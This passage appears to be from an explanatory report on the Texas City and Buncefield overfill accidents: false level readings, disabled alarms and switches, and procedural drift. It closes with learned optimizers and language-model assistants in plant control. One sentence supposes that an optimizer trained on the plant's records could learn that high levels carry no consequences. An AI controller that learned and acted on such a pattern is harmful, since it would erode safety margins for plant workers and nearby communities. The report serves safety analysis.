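The height *h* does not appear in the second equation, so once the body is fully submerged, the reading changes only when the liquid's density changes, even if the level keeps rising.

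The CSB had the transmitter tested in three liquids and found that, fully submerged, it would read 100% at a specific gravity of 0.705. With that value for *s₀*, the equation gives these readings:

- Cold raffinate has a specific gravity of about 0.67, so the reading is 0.67/0.705, or 95%.
- At 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, the specific gravity is about 0.55, so the reading is 0.55/0.705, or 78%.

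The screen showed 78% at 13:04. The figure for cold liquid fits less well, since the actual readings were 97% to 99%, but the overall fall is consistent with the liquid becoming about a fifth less dense. In effect, the board operator's level reading was tracking the rising temperature at the bottom of the tower, and it would have fallen in the same way whether the tower held 13 feet of liquid or 158.

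Heating made the liquid less dense, which raised the real level and lowered the reading. At Milford Haven, the debutaniser's false level reading froze and the flare drum's saturated, and an attentive operator might become suspicious of a number that never moves. The Texas City reading instead fell smoothly, as the board operator expected it to in a tower that was warming up. He believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, but with the transmitter submerged in hot raffinate, the reading could never exceed that range.

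The transmitter's calibration was partly at fault. Investigators found the transmitter set for a specific gravity of 0.8. Its data sheet had not been updated since 1975, when the tower did a different job with a different feed, and technicians did not normally receive the sheet because it was kept in an engineer's office. Even the 0.8 setting was unreliable, because by the equation above, an instrument truly calibrated for 0.8 would have read 84% when submerged in cold raffinate, well below what the screen showed.

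A correct setting for hot raffinate would have helped only partly. With *s₀* at 0.55, the submerged transmitter would have stayed at the top of its range all morning. This saturated reading would have given no information about the depth of liquid above the range, but it would not have suggested that the tower was draining. The same setting would have exaggerated the level in a cold tower, showing 100% when the liquid covered only about 82% of the span. No single density setting is accurate for both a cold tower and a hot one, and the tower heats up during every start-up.

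A pressure instrument at the bottom would not have had this problem, because it responds to the weight of the liquid above it, which heating hardly changes. At a specific gravity of 0.6, 158 feet of liquid adds about 41 psi at the base, compared with about 2 psi for nine feet. The splitter had neither this kind of instrument nor a second displacer higher up, both of which the CSB lists among the ways to detect a very high level.

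### The instruments that should have exposed the error

The tower had a sight glass, a window that let an operator standing beside the tower see the liquid, but dark residue had made it unreadable for years. The board operator knew this and did not ask anyone to look. A clean glass would have shown only the bottom of the tower, but a full glass alongside a falling reading would have shown that the transmitter was wrong. Technicians also needed the glass to calibrate the transmitter, so the residue helped the error persist.

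The separate high-level switch failed because worn, misaligned parts jammed its mechanism. Plant records listed several repair orders for it as completed in the previous two years, but maintenance workers told the CSB that the repairs had never been finished. One order showed no labour or materials.

The silence of this alarm further misled the board operator, who took it as confirmation that the level had fallen. But the switch should have tripped at 7.9 feet, and the transmitter had shown a higher level than that since the night shift, so one of the two instruments had to be wrong. He could not have worked this out, because neither the start-up procedure, the control system nor the training materials gave the switch's setting.

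The high-level alarm on the blowdown drum probably failed because its float had a hole in it and had filled with liquid. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a metal rod, which would not detect a float that had filled with liquid.

The outflow meter was also wrong. After the board operator closed the valve at 09:43, the meter still showed 4,300 barrels a day, and at 10:10 it showed 4,100, though little or nothing was leaving the tower. BP suggests that this error may have led him to think he had some outflow. He told the CSB that he knew the valve was shut, and if so, the meter probably did less harm than the level reading. Even so, the error kept the screen from showing zero, which would have been hard to overlook for three hours.

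Before the start-up, operators had reported that the transmitter gave inaccurate readings and that the sight glass was dirty. Leaking isolation valves had prevented repairs while the unit was running. Workers replaced those valves during the shutdown, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the transmitter before the restart. On 22 March, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the procedure to show that the checks were complete. The board operator and the others running the start-up did not know that the transmitter was inaccurate.

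### Inflow on one screen, outflow on another

A mass balance can also give the level without a level instrument, but at Texas City the inflow and outflow were on separate screens, and neither showed the balance. The HSE had directed its lessons from Milford Haven, which included displaying mass balances, at the British refining industry, including BP. The Texas City start-up procedure did not mention the calculation, and the CSB found no evidence that operators were trained to do it.

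The tower holds about 910 gallons per foot of height. A feed of 20,000 barrels a day is 35,000 gallons an hour, which raises the level by about 38 feet an hour if nothing leaves. The drum that collects the light product was still empty, so nothing was leaving from the top either. Starting from 13 feet at 09:51, the level would have reached about 68 feet by 11:16 and 123 feet by 12:42.

The CSB gives 67 and 140 feet for those times. Its investigators also used mass balances, so the agreement at 11:16 is not independent confirmation. The gap at the later time is probably mostly due to the liquid expanding, which the simple sum leaves out.

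The sum would have exposed the error even with the false readings included. If an operator had started from the 8.85 feet implied by the screen and counted the meter's 4,100 barrels a day as real outflow, the calculated level at 12:42 would still have been about 96 feet, while the screen showed eight. The false flow reading at Texas City accounted for only a fifth of the feed, whereas the one at Milford Haven was large enough to explain where the liquid was going. A display with the two flows side by side would have shown the board operator an inflow of 20,000 barrels a day and an outflow of 4,100, hour after hour, beside a falling level.

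### Nineteen start-ups

The board operator's high level was not unusual. The CSB went through the computer records of all 19 start-ups of the splitter between April 2000 and the day of the accident:

- In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour.
- The level passed the high alarm setting 65 times, and the tower ran for more than 50 hours with that alarm on.
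- The low alarm went off nine times, for a total of a little over five hours.
- In 14 start-ups, the pressure went above its alarm setting.
- Only one start-up kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its limits.

An October 2005 count by the Chemical Safety Board found excess levels in 13 of the 16 previous start-ups. The final figures replace that count and cover more start-ups, but they may still be too low. The transmitter reads below 100% when submerged in hot liquid, so if the figures relied on its readings, some hours with the liquid far above the transmitter's span would be counted as normal.

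Operators ran the level high during start-ups because it swung widely and they had good reason to fear a low level. If the tower ran out of liquid at the bottom, the flow to the furnace would stop, which could damage the furnace tubes. A trip guarded against this by shutting down the furnace, which also stopped the start-up. The procedure called for a level of 50%, but operators said a drop from there could lose the flow. The day board operator could not recall seeing a start-up with the level as low as 50%. To keep control during the swings, operators also put the outlet valve in manual, against the procedure.

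A high level, by contrast, triggered no trip, and the main alarm was on so often during start-ups that it no longer indicated anything unusual. BP's list of safe operating limits for the unit gave no upper limit for the level in the splitter. A computer program was supposed to report to managers whenever a unit went outside its limits, but it had no limit for this level either, and nobody had ever switched on its reporting feature. Operators therefore learned from experience that low levels ruined start-ups and high levels had no consequences. An optimizer trained on the same records could learn the same thing.

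There had been warnings before the accident. At least two start-ups since the start of 2003 had raised the pressure above the relief valves' set pressures and probably opened the valves. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit had overfilled while its level reading stayed at 91% and operators struggled for 24 hours to bring the level down. Its relief valves opened and released vapour from the blowdown stack.

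Safety reviews did not correct the habit, partly because they relied on the instruments. The unit's 1993 hazard analysis counted the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A later review of the relief system concluded that an overfill was not credible, citing the transmitter and its alarm. Yet neither review led the refinery to class the instruments as safety-critical, which would have given them priority for testing and repair.

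### BP's explanation and the CSB's

BP published its interim report seven weeks after the explosion. It concluded that the accident would not have happened if operators had followed the start-up procedure, or if someone had stepped in earlier. It also criticized the lack of supervision, the position of the trailers and the use of an open stack, and acknowledged that the procedure was out of date.

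BP was very probably right on the narrow point about the procedure, which required the outlet valve to be in automatic with a setpoint of 50%. The false reading never fell below 78% between the night filling and the overflow, so the loop would have kept opening the valve even when the reading was wrong by 150 feet. The valve might not have kept up at first, since it had passed only 12,000 barrels a day when 70% open that morning. But a rising level would have pushed more liquid out, and the liquid would have been unlikely to reach 158 feet.

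This account does not explain why the operators departed from the procedure, or why the same departures had been routine for five years. It also makes more of the difference in heating between this start-up and earlier ones than the records support. On 23 March, the temperature of the liquid returning from the furnace rose by 73°F an hour, above the limit of 50°F, but in most of the earlier start-ups it had risen by more than 100°F an hour.

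BP also wrote that the board operator overfilled the tower without understanding that a very high level would raise the pressure. This implies that the operator knew the level and misjudged its effect, but the operator believed the liquid was at about eight feet. BP's investigators had not yet tested the instruments when they wrote this account, and listed those tests among the work still to do.

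The CSB accepted that the operators' actions were immediate causes, then asked why those actions had made sense to them. It attributed them to a combination of broken instruments, a poor display, weak training, missing supervision and managers who tolerated outdated procedures. Those managers certified the start-up procedure as complete every year, but allowed operators to mark any step "not applicable" and proceed another way. Cost cutting had reduced both staff and training.

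These conditions explain why a dangerous way of starting the tower had become normal and why nobody detected the error in three hours. They do not by themselves explain why the tower overflowed on 23 March, since they were also present during the earlier start-ups. That morning, the outlet stayed shut for an unusually long time because of the pause in the start-up and the misunderstanding over the tanks. The procedure had no instructions for a start-up that stopped halfway and resumed with another crew.

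The two accounts imply different remedies. Stricter enforcement should prevent a repeat if departure from the procedure was the main cause. But operators expected the procedure's 50% level to shut down the furnace, so enforcement without a better procedure would have met resistance or interrupted start-ups. The CSB instead recommended active safeguards for towers where overfilling could have severe consequences, such as a separate system that cuts the feed when the level is high. If that system had been set to trip at the height of the existing alarms, it would also have interrupted most of the earlier start-ups, so the tower would have needed better level control as well.

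In December 2005, seven months after BP's interim report, a distillation tower at the company's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up. Its outlet valve was closed and its newly installed level transmitter had failed. Two pressure indicators that might have revealed the high level were not working either.

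## Buncefield, 2005: a stuck tank gauge and a disabled switch

Tank 912 at Buncefield had the kind of separate high-level trip that the CSB recommended after Texas City. On the night of 10 December 2005, the control room staff were handling a routine pipeline delivery of gasoline, with no storm or start-up.

The tank belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture owned 60% by Total and 40% by Chevron. HOSL had directors but no employees, so Total's staff ran its site. The two supervisors on duty in the control room that night controlled one of the depot's three pipelines, the Finaline. Controllers elsewhere ran the other two, which belonged to United Kingdom Oil Pipelines (UKOP).

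### Tank 912 through the night

The delivery began at about 18:50, ten minutes before a change of shift, through the southern UKOP line. The judgment in the civil case over the damage, *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), found that the consignment was 8,400 cubic metres and that Tank 912 had room for 4,971 below its "high" alarm. At about 550 cubic metres an hour, that space would fill in about nine hours, so the supervisors would have to move the delivery to another tank by about 04:00. They could calculate this time without a level gauge, but they needed the flow rate, and no instrument at HOSL showed the flow in the UKOP lines.

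A stock check that ended at about 01:30 found nothing unusual. At about 03:05 the level reading stopped rising.

| Time | Reading | Calculated level | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:05 | 12.188 m | 12.19 m | The gauge sticks |
| 03:29 | 12.188 m | 12.63 m | The "high" alarm should sound |
| 03:34 | 12.188 m | 12.73 m | The "high-high" alarm should sound |
| About 03:55 | 12.188 m | 13.11 m | The separate switch should stop the inflow |
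| 05:20 | 12.188 m | Full | The tank begins to overflow |

The levels and most of the times come from Steel's judgment. The time for the switch is an estimate based on the level rising about 1.1 metres an hour. On these figures, the switch should have acted 85 minutes before the tank was full.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008) reprints a progress report from May 2006 that puts the frozen reading at about two thirds full. Steel's figure of 96% of working capacity is more credible. A 6,000 cubic metre tank that was two thirds full at 03:05 would have taken more than three and a half hours to fill at 550 cubic metres an hour, so it would not have overflowed before the explosion.

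Gasoline ran out of vents in the tank roof and broke into droplets as it fell. The lighter parts evaporated and chilled the humid air, forming a white mist that site cameras recorded from 05:38. At 05:50 a tanker driver told the supervisors about a strong smell of gasoline, and one of them went to look. Three minutes later, the flow into the tank rose to about 890 cubic metres an hour, because the pipeline had stopped supplying another depot and now sent all its flow to Buncefield.

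At 05:59 the supervisor outside radioed that a tank seemed to have split. His colleague in the control room correctly took it to be Tank 912, but thought the Finaline was filling it. He switched the Finaline to another tank, while gasoline from the UKOP line kept flowing into Tank 912. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapor cloud, which exploded almost at once.

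Estimates of the spill differ, probably because they assume different starting times. Steel puts it at about 300 tonnes. The COMAH Competent Authority, which enforces Britain's major-hazard rules, puts it at more than 250,000 litres, and 250,000 litres of gasoline weighs less than 200 tonnes. The flow rates give about 420,000 litres (a little over 300 tonnes) if the overflow began at 05:20, and about 265,000 litres if it began at 05:37, the time by which the Competent Authority says gasoline was spilling.

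### The wrong pipeline

The supervisor's mistake about the pipeline seems to have begun the night before. During that shift he switched the Finaline to Tank 915 but told the day supervisor that it was feeding Tank 912. The day supervisor discovered the error and directed the UKOP delivery into Tank 912. The day supervisor did not mention this change at the evening handover, because staff thought the arrangement satisfactory as long as gasoline went into gasoline tanks. The handover form covered only the Finaline.

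None of the supervisors gave evidence at the civil trial, so Steel had to rely on records and on what the supervisors had told Total's investigators. The records conflict. Two entries from that night, one made at 19:02, were written as if the UKOP line was filling Tank 912. Steel nevertheless thought the supervisor had probably been confused about what was happening at the terminal for the whole shift.

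If so, the mistake may have mattered long before 05:59. The Finaline was adding a net 140 cubic metres an hour to its tank, and 240 from about 01:00. Even at the higher rate, it would have taken about 20 hours to fill Tank 912 to its high alarm. A supervisor who believed the Finaline was filling Tank 912 had no reason to plan a change of tank that night. This is an inference about the supervisor only, because his colleague's beliefs are less clear.

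### A gauge that stuck about once a week

Tank 912 had a servo gauge, in which a small displacer hangs on a wire at the surface of the liquid. A motor winds the wire in or out as the surface moves, and the length of wire gives the level. Unlike the fixed displacer at Texas City, this one can follow the liquid up the tank, but if the drum, gears or bearings stick, it stops and the reading freezes.

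The tank returned to service after maintenance on 31 August 2005. Between then and 11 December, its gauge stuck at least 14 times, about once a week. This happened sometimes while the tank was filling and sometimes while it was emptying, and investigators found no pattern.

Supervisors often cleared the fault themselves by "stowing" the gauge, which meant raising the displacer to the top of its travel and letting it settle back on the liquid. This usually restored a correct reading quickly, so it was a reasonable thing to do during a shift, but it also left no visible fault for anyone else to find. Supervisors only sometimes logged the sticking as a fault. None of the 14 cases was in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing.

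Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the gauges, also overlooked the recurring fault. Its engineers visited the gauge four times. They found stiffness in the gears, adjusted them and noted that the main drum needed new bearings, which nobody fitted. The gauge was working when they left, so each visit looked like a success. Motherwell had no system for spotting repeated faults on one instrument, and nobody seems to have considered replacing the whole gauge head. At the end of November, more senior Motherwell staff visited to discuss differences between gauge readings and manual measurements in several tanks, including Tank 912, but they did not address the sticking.

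The evidence needed to diagnose the unreliable gauge was spread across sources including shift notes, Motherwell's visit reports and the level records on the depot's computer. After the accident, investigators combined these sources to count the gauge's failures. The underlying fault remains unknown.

A stuck gauge had almost caused an overflow before. In August 2003, the gauge on another HOSL tank, Tank 903, stuck while the UKOP line was filling the tank. The level rose about four metres, past the high-high alarm, until the tank's separate high-level switch closed the inlet valve. According to Steel, the same two supervisors were on duty then and in December 2005. The incident report listed an inadequate procedure as a factor and reached Total's head office, which did not respond.

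### Alarms that could not sound

The gauging system, the computer system that displayed tank levels, had three high-level alarms for each tank, set at successively higher levels. All three used the gauge reading, as the alarm did in the one-tank example, so one frozen reading could keep them all from sounding. After 03:05 the reading stayed at 12.188 metres, below the lower of the two fixed alarm settings, 12.630 metres.

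The gauge had followed the tank level for more than eight hours when it stuck 44 centimetres below the high alarm level. If it had stuck half an hour later, both fixed alarms would already have sounded.

The third alarm, the "user" alarm, could have made the outcome depend less on that luck. Supervisors could set it at any level. If one had set it at 12 metres, it would have sounded about ten minutes before the gauge stuck, leaving well over two hours to move the delivery. But according to Steel, the supervisors hardly ever used it.

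Staff used the fixed alarms as a signal to change tanks. After the accident, the gauging system's data showed that more than 20% of fills had reached a high-level alarm. Space was short, and one manager told the court that he considered this acceptable. The American Petroleum Institute's guide to preventing overfills, which Steel took as best practice, rules out using alarms this way. It tells operators to plan each delivery, compare the remaining space with the remaining volume as the tank fills, and treat alarms as an extra protection. If a gauge sticks, the delivery should stop until the gauge works again or staff have a manual substitute.

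HOSL had no written procedure for filling a tank safely. Two work instructions covered making the most of tank space, and their only statement about overfilling was that the roof-mounted switch prevents it.

Total argued in court that written instructions would have made no difference, because the supervisor knew his job and had filled tanks properly before, so his mind must have been elsewhere that night. Steel disagreed because, without a written standard, managers had nothing to train supervisors in or check their work against, and careless habits tend to develop in routine jobs. The records support him, since a practice that appears in a fifth of all fills is not one person's lapse. But it is harder to show that a procedure would have made someone look at Tank 912 between 03:05 and 05:20, especially when the single gauging screen could fully show only one tank at a time.

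### The movement check that nobody used

The gauging system could also raise an alarm that did not depend on the level reaching a set point. A supervisor could enter the intended movement for a tank, such as filling, and the system could raise an alarm if the measured level was not moving in that direction.

Checking that the level rises while a tank is filling is a very simple form of mass balance. It needs only the direction of the change, so it would have worked without the missing flow data from the UKOP line. At 1.1 metres an hour, the level should rise by almost two centimetres a minute, and the gauge displayed millimetres. A few minutes of a constant reading in a tank marked as filling would have shown the fault.

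The function did not help that night because nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912, and the supervisors did not use it as intended on other nights either. No operating procedure mentioned it. Steel also found that the supervisors almost never used the system's direction indicators.

The Competent Authority gives a somewhat different account, in which only later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when level measurements and filling data were inconsistent, and an upgrade might have alerted the supervisors. The two accounts may describe different checks, one that uses actual filling data and one that uses only the direction a supervisor has entered. If so, HOSL lacked the first, better check but already had the second, which could have detected this fault.

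The movement check relied on a supervisor to enter the right direction, and many tanks at Buncefield filled from a pipeline while they supplied road tankers, so their levels could rise, fall or stay still. The supervisor's confusion about the pipeline would not have mattered, because Tank 912 was filling whichever line fed it. It is uncertain how he would have responded to an alarm, but the usual response to a stuck gauge, stowing it, would probably have been enough, since a displacer that settled properly on the liquid would have shown the true level and set off the ordinary alarms.

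Two other records contradicted the frozen reading. The gauging system's database showed that the tank's inlet valve was open and that the temperature in the tank kept rising after 03:00, because the incoming gasoline was warmer than the gasoline already there. Investigators used both to confirm that the tank had kept filling. Neither would have stood out to a supervisor, and the system did not compare them with the level reading.

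### How a test could disable the switch

The separate high-level switch in the roof of Tank 912 operated the trip, which was the last protection. Inside the tank, a light deck floated on the gasoline to reduce evaporation. If the deck rose far enough to lift a weight hanging from the switch, a magnet inside the switch moved up to a sealed electrical contact. That should have sounded an alarm in the control room and made the pipeline operator's computer close the valve that fed the tank.

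On 11 December no signal reached the pipeline operator. After the accident, investigators simulated the alarm signal from an electrical substation on the site and found that the alarm panel and the link to the pipeline operator worked. The fault was therefore nearer the tank, in the switch or its wiring. The fire had damaged the wiring, but the Competent Authority later traced the failure to a lever on the switch.

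The lever let technicians test the switch without filling the tank. It had three positions:

- In the horizontal position, the switch worked normally.
- In the raised position, the lever lifted the magnet as a rising deck would, so the alarm sounded.
- In the lowered position, it held the magnet down, and the rising deck could no longer operate the switch.

The lever had a lowered position because the same model of switch could also detect low levels, but that position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal between tests. Without one, the lever could fall under its own weight and the pull of the weight below.

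A successful test could therefore disable the switch. The technician raised the lever, the alarm sounded, and then the unsecured lever dropped. Until the tank filled, a disabled switch looked the same from the control room as a working one. The Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009) says that Motherwell had recently tested the switch and that it had no padlock to hold it in its operating position.

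Two differences from earlier switches made this possible. On the original 1987 design, the test handle sat in a notch that held it in place, so the padlock was only an extra precaution. In 1996 the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, replaced the handle with a larger lever that was simpler to make but had no notch, so only the padlock held it in place. The electrical contact had also changed. In the version TAV intended for alarms, the magnet normally sat level with the contact, so the alarm sounded if the lever moved either way, including if it fell. Motherwell ordered a version with a change-over contact, in which the magnet normally sat below the contact. If the lever fell on this version, the magnet moved further away and the alarm did not sound.

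### What the designer, the installer and the site knew

TAV knew how the lever worked and that its switches were used at hazardous sites. Its instructions said to relock the lever after a test, but described the padlock as a security feature. TAV had checked that the redesigned switch did everything the old one did, but had not considered fully what would happen if the padlock was missing. It also considered change-over contacts inadvisable for alarms, but supplied them without asking what the switch was for.

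Motherwell's staff were very experienced, but the company did not obtain the technical data that would have explained the lever. They thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and fitted the switch without it on 1 July 2004. Many of TAV's other customers thought the same and left it off because their sites were secure. When so many users make the same mistake, the instructions are a more likely cause than one installer's carelessness, although the Competent Authority held that Motherwell should have known better.

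HOSL's staff asked for a replacement for a failed switch without giving Motherwell a specification of the original. They treated the new switch as equivalent, although it looked different and had a different test mechanism. HOSL's own safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but no review took place. Nobody added a step for the padlock to the test procedure. While they waited for the replacement, staff had kept Tank 912 in use for about three months with a switch they knew was not working.

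Each company therefore relied on another to mention or ask about the padlock, without which the switch did not work reliably. TAV had enough information to work out this problem, and the site's tank depended on the switch, but the companies' ordinary sales and service contracts never required anyone to discuss the padlock. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

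In 2010 a criminal court fined five companies over the accident and the pollution that followed. Total was fined £2.6 million, HOSL £1.45 million, the pipeline operator British Pipeline Agency £300,000, and TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each.

### The control structure, with the contractors

In the table, the beliefs of the pipeline controllers, TAV and the managers are inferred from what they did or wrote.

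| Controller | What it could change | What it took to be true | The actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room supervisors | The tank that received the delivery | An alarm would sound before the tank was too full | The alarms depended on a stuck gauge |
| High-level switch and trip | The valves on the incoming pipelines | The deck had not reached the weight | The deck had passed that level by about 03:55 |
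| UKOP pipeline controllers | The flow into Tank 912 | The tank had room for the delivery | The tank was full from about 05:20 |
| Motherwell | Repairs to the gauge, and the fitting and testing of the switch | The gauge worked after each visit, and the padlock only prevented tampering | The gauge continued to stick, and the switch needed the padlock |
| TAV | The design of the switch and its instructions | Users would lock the lever after every test | The switch on Tank 912 had no padlock |
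| HOSL and Total managers | Procedures, maintenance and contracts | The switch would prevent an overfill | Neither the gauge nor the switch was reliable |

Neither the supervisors nor the trip took the action that would have stopped the overfill, and the pipeline controllers increased the flow when the tank was already overflowing. Elliott's CAST analysis reaches the same conclusion about the supervisors and the trip. Information about the gauge was shared as poorly as information about the switch. Motherwell was responsible for both devices, but neither its staff nor the site's managers compared what they knew about them.

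That comparison mattered because the site tolerated faults in each device on the grounds that it had the other. The Competent Authority points out that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Supervisors who cleared a stuck gauge and carried on filling could reasonably think that the switch would catch any mistake, as it had in 2003.

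At least one supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. But a second switch of the same model, fitted and tested in the same way, could have failed for the same reason as the first.

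## Learned optimizers in operating plants, and whether the accidents apply to them

None of the three plants had a learned optimizer. The accidents are relevant to learned optimizers only if those now in use sit in similar places in a plant, rely on similar readings and have similar control over flows. Several companies have put learned systems in charge of distillation columns, gas treatment or cooling equipment. Most published accounts of these systems come from the companies that run or sell them, and they cover savings in much more detail than failures.

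### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Managers decided whether to follow the advice, and the cooling systems used about 40% less energy (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). In August 2018, Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling at several data centres directly.

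Cooling Post reports that every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one expected to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The local control system checked the actions before carrying them out. According to 9to5Google, the software also discarded actions it rated as low-confidence. Operators could exit AI control at any time, which returned the site to its ordinary control rules. Google, the only source for the efficiency figures, reported that cooling efficiency had improved by 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later.

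These limits are sensible, although a confidence check tests the proposed action, not the readings it is based on. The hazard is also different, because a loss of cooling in a data centre does not release gasoline into the air.

A later case concerns the level in a distillation column, the quantity that operators lost track of at Milford Haven and Texas City. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold a column's level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, trained a model to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried actions in a simulator and learned which ones scored well.

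Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 Yokogawa conference talk about the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Engineers built the simulator from plant data and retrained the model whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The model then ran the column alone for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product.

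Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Engineers put rule-based limits on the model and kept the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic actions that block or stop equipment when a condition fails). Operators can stop the model and return to ordinary control.

The company formally adopted the system in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023), and by Sakura's account it has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. In its first year it used about 40% less steam than manual control, according to the two companies, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The team chose this column because it needed a lot of manual work, so a column that already runs well would probably save less. The four years of use are better evidence, because the customer could have gone back to manual control.

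The accounts describe the model as adjusting valves, not setpoints, so it may work lower in the control hierarchy than most optimizers and do the level loop's job itself.

Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger process, the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned agents control it together. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, engineers introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in power. These are Yokogawa's figures, and the detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project.

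Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* also reports Yokogawa's claim that such a controller can, to a certain extent, handle situations that are new to it. The outcome of an overfill would depend on how far that ability goes.

### Learned systems on refinery columns

ENEOS, the oil company in the same group, and the AI firm Preferred Networks developed systems that run two units at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. ENEOS (2023) describes a butadiene extraction unit that has been under AI control since January 2023. The system uses 363 sensors for its predictions, and in tests it adjusted nine valves at once. ENEOS (2024) describes a crude distillation unit, the first major column that crude oil passes through, that has been under AI control since January 2024. Its system monitors 24 key quantities among as many as 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves.

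The crude unit's system keeps working while operators change the crude oil or the throughput. ENEOS reports better stability and efficiency than under manual operation but gives no figures. It also does not say in its two releases which limits engineers put on the systems or when operators should switch them off.

The nearest equivalent to the equipment at Milford Haven is in Utah, where Big West Oil uses a learned optimizer on the debutaniser of its catalytic cracker. Legrande (2025), an operations specialist at the refinery, describes it in the trade magazine PTQ with a co-author from Imubit, which supplied the optimizer. The column was too small for its job and often ran near or beyond flooding, the point at which rising vapour keeps liquid from draining. Operators tended to run it cautiously, and results varied from one operator to the next.

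Imubit trained a neural network on the plant's records to simulate the plant, then trained the optimizer on hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. The optimizer now adjusts the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature where reflux returns. Users set its constraints, and operators can turn it off. Staff of the refinery and the vendor report 2% more throughput.

Neither of the two adjustments the article names cuts the feed to the column. This suggests that if the bottom outlet stuck shut, as at Milford Haven, the optimizer might detect that something was wrong, but a person or another controller would have to stop the inflow.

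The 2% comes from running steadily close to a limit. Big West made a similar gain on another column, where staff had kept the diesel's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, 5–10°F above specification. A learned estimate of the flash point let them reduce that margin by about 4–5°F. The margin protected product quality rather than the column's safety, but in both cases a better model let the refinery run with less room for error, which works as long as the model is right.

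Imubit's optimizers write new setpoints every few minutes, according to an article by the company in PTQ (2026). Imubit's *Operational excellence in oil and gas* describes the same arrangement as in the one-tank example, in which engineers set the limits and the safety system is separate. PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* gives figures of more than 90 applications and an extra $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel for refiners, but these are Imubit's own claims.

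*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning has trouble with hard constraints, meaning limits that a controller must never break. This is a technical reason to keep the limits outside the learned model. The paper proposes combining learning with the operating recipes and simple controllers that plants already use, so that people can still follow what the system does.

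### Language models in the control room

Unlike the systems above, which choose numerical settings, language models have entered control rooms mainly as advisers. Honeywell, another maker of control systems, began selling its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026. It combines past and current plant data with language models to advise operators, according to ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*. In pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance.

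In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced a broader product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions. The company demonstrated it at a Borouge petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026) says that the software can sometimes take corrective action itself, and that Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026.

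Graeme Laycock of Honeywell describes a more limited role for the software in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*. It explains what it has detected and makes changes that the user has approved. It can also supply a calculated value when a sensor malfunctions. In Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder*, he says users can type an instruction, such as reducing a feed rate if the temperature reaches a certain level, and the assistant asks them to confirm it.

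These accounts leave it unclear which actions need a person's approval. Each plant may be able to choose, but that is a guess. The approval requirements determine whether the software is an adviser or a controller in the plant's control structure.

The evidence of benefit is thin. Indian Chemical News links the 5-to-10-minute warning to Experion Cognition, but ChemXplore attributes the same figure to pilots of the earlier assistant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* reports that the companies cite a potential 20% gain in efficiency at Borouge. A few minutes' notice of an alarm would have made little difference in the three accidents, because the operators had between two and four hours to act but lacked an accurate picture of the plant.

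*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) pairs an agent that has more authority with an auditable safety gate. As the title indicates, the work uses a benchmark rather than an operating plant.

### Official guidance

The main official text is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner bodies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including a DCS. BP and other companies contributed to the guidance, which is voluntary.

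CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such models may be unreliable and can produce false information that sounds plausible. They expect language models to work mostly in business networks, with predictive models closer to the equipment. Honeywell's assistant uses a language model built into the control system, much nearer the equipment than they expect, though operators may still make the decisions.

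For AI that directly influences control, the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise plant owners to:

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control;
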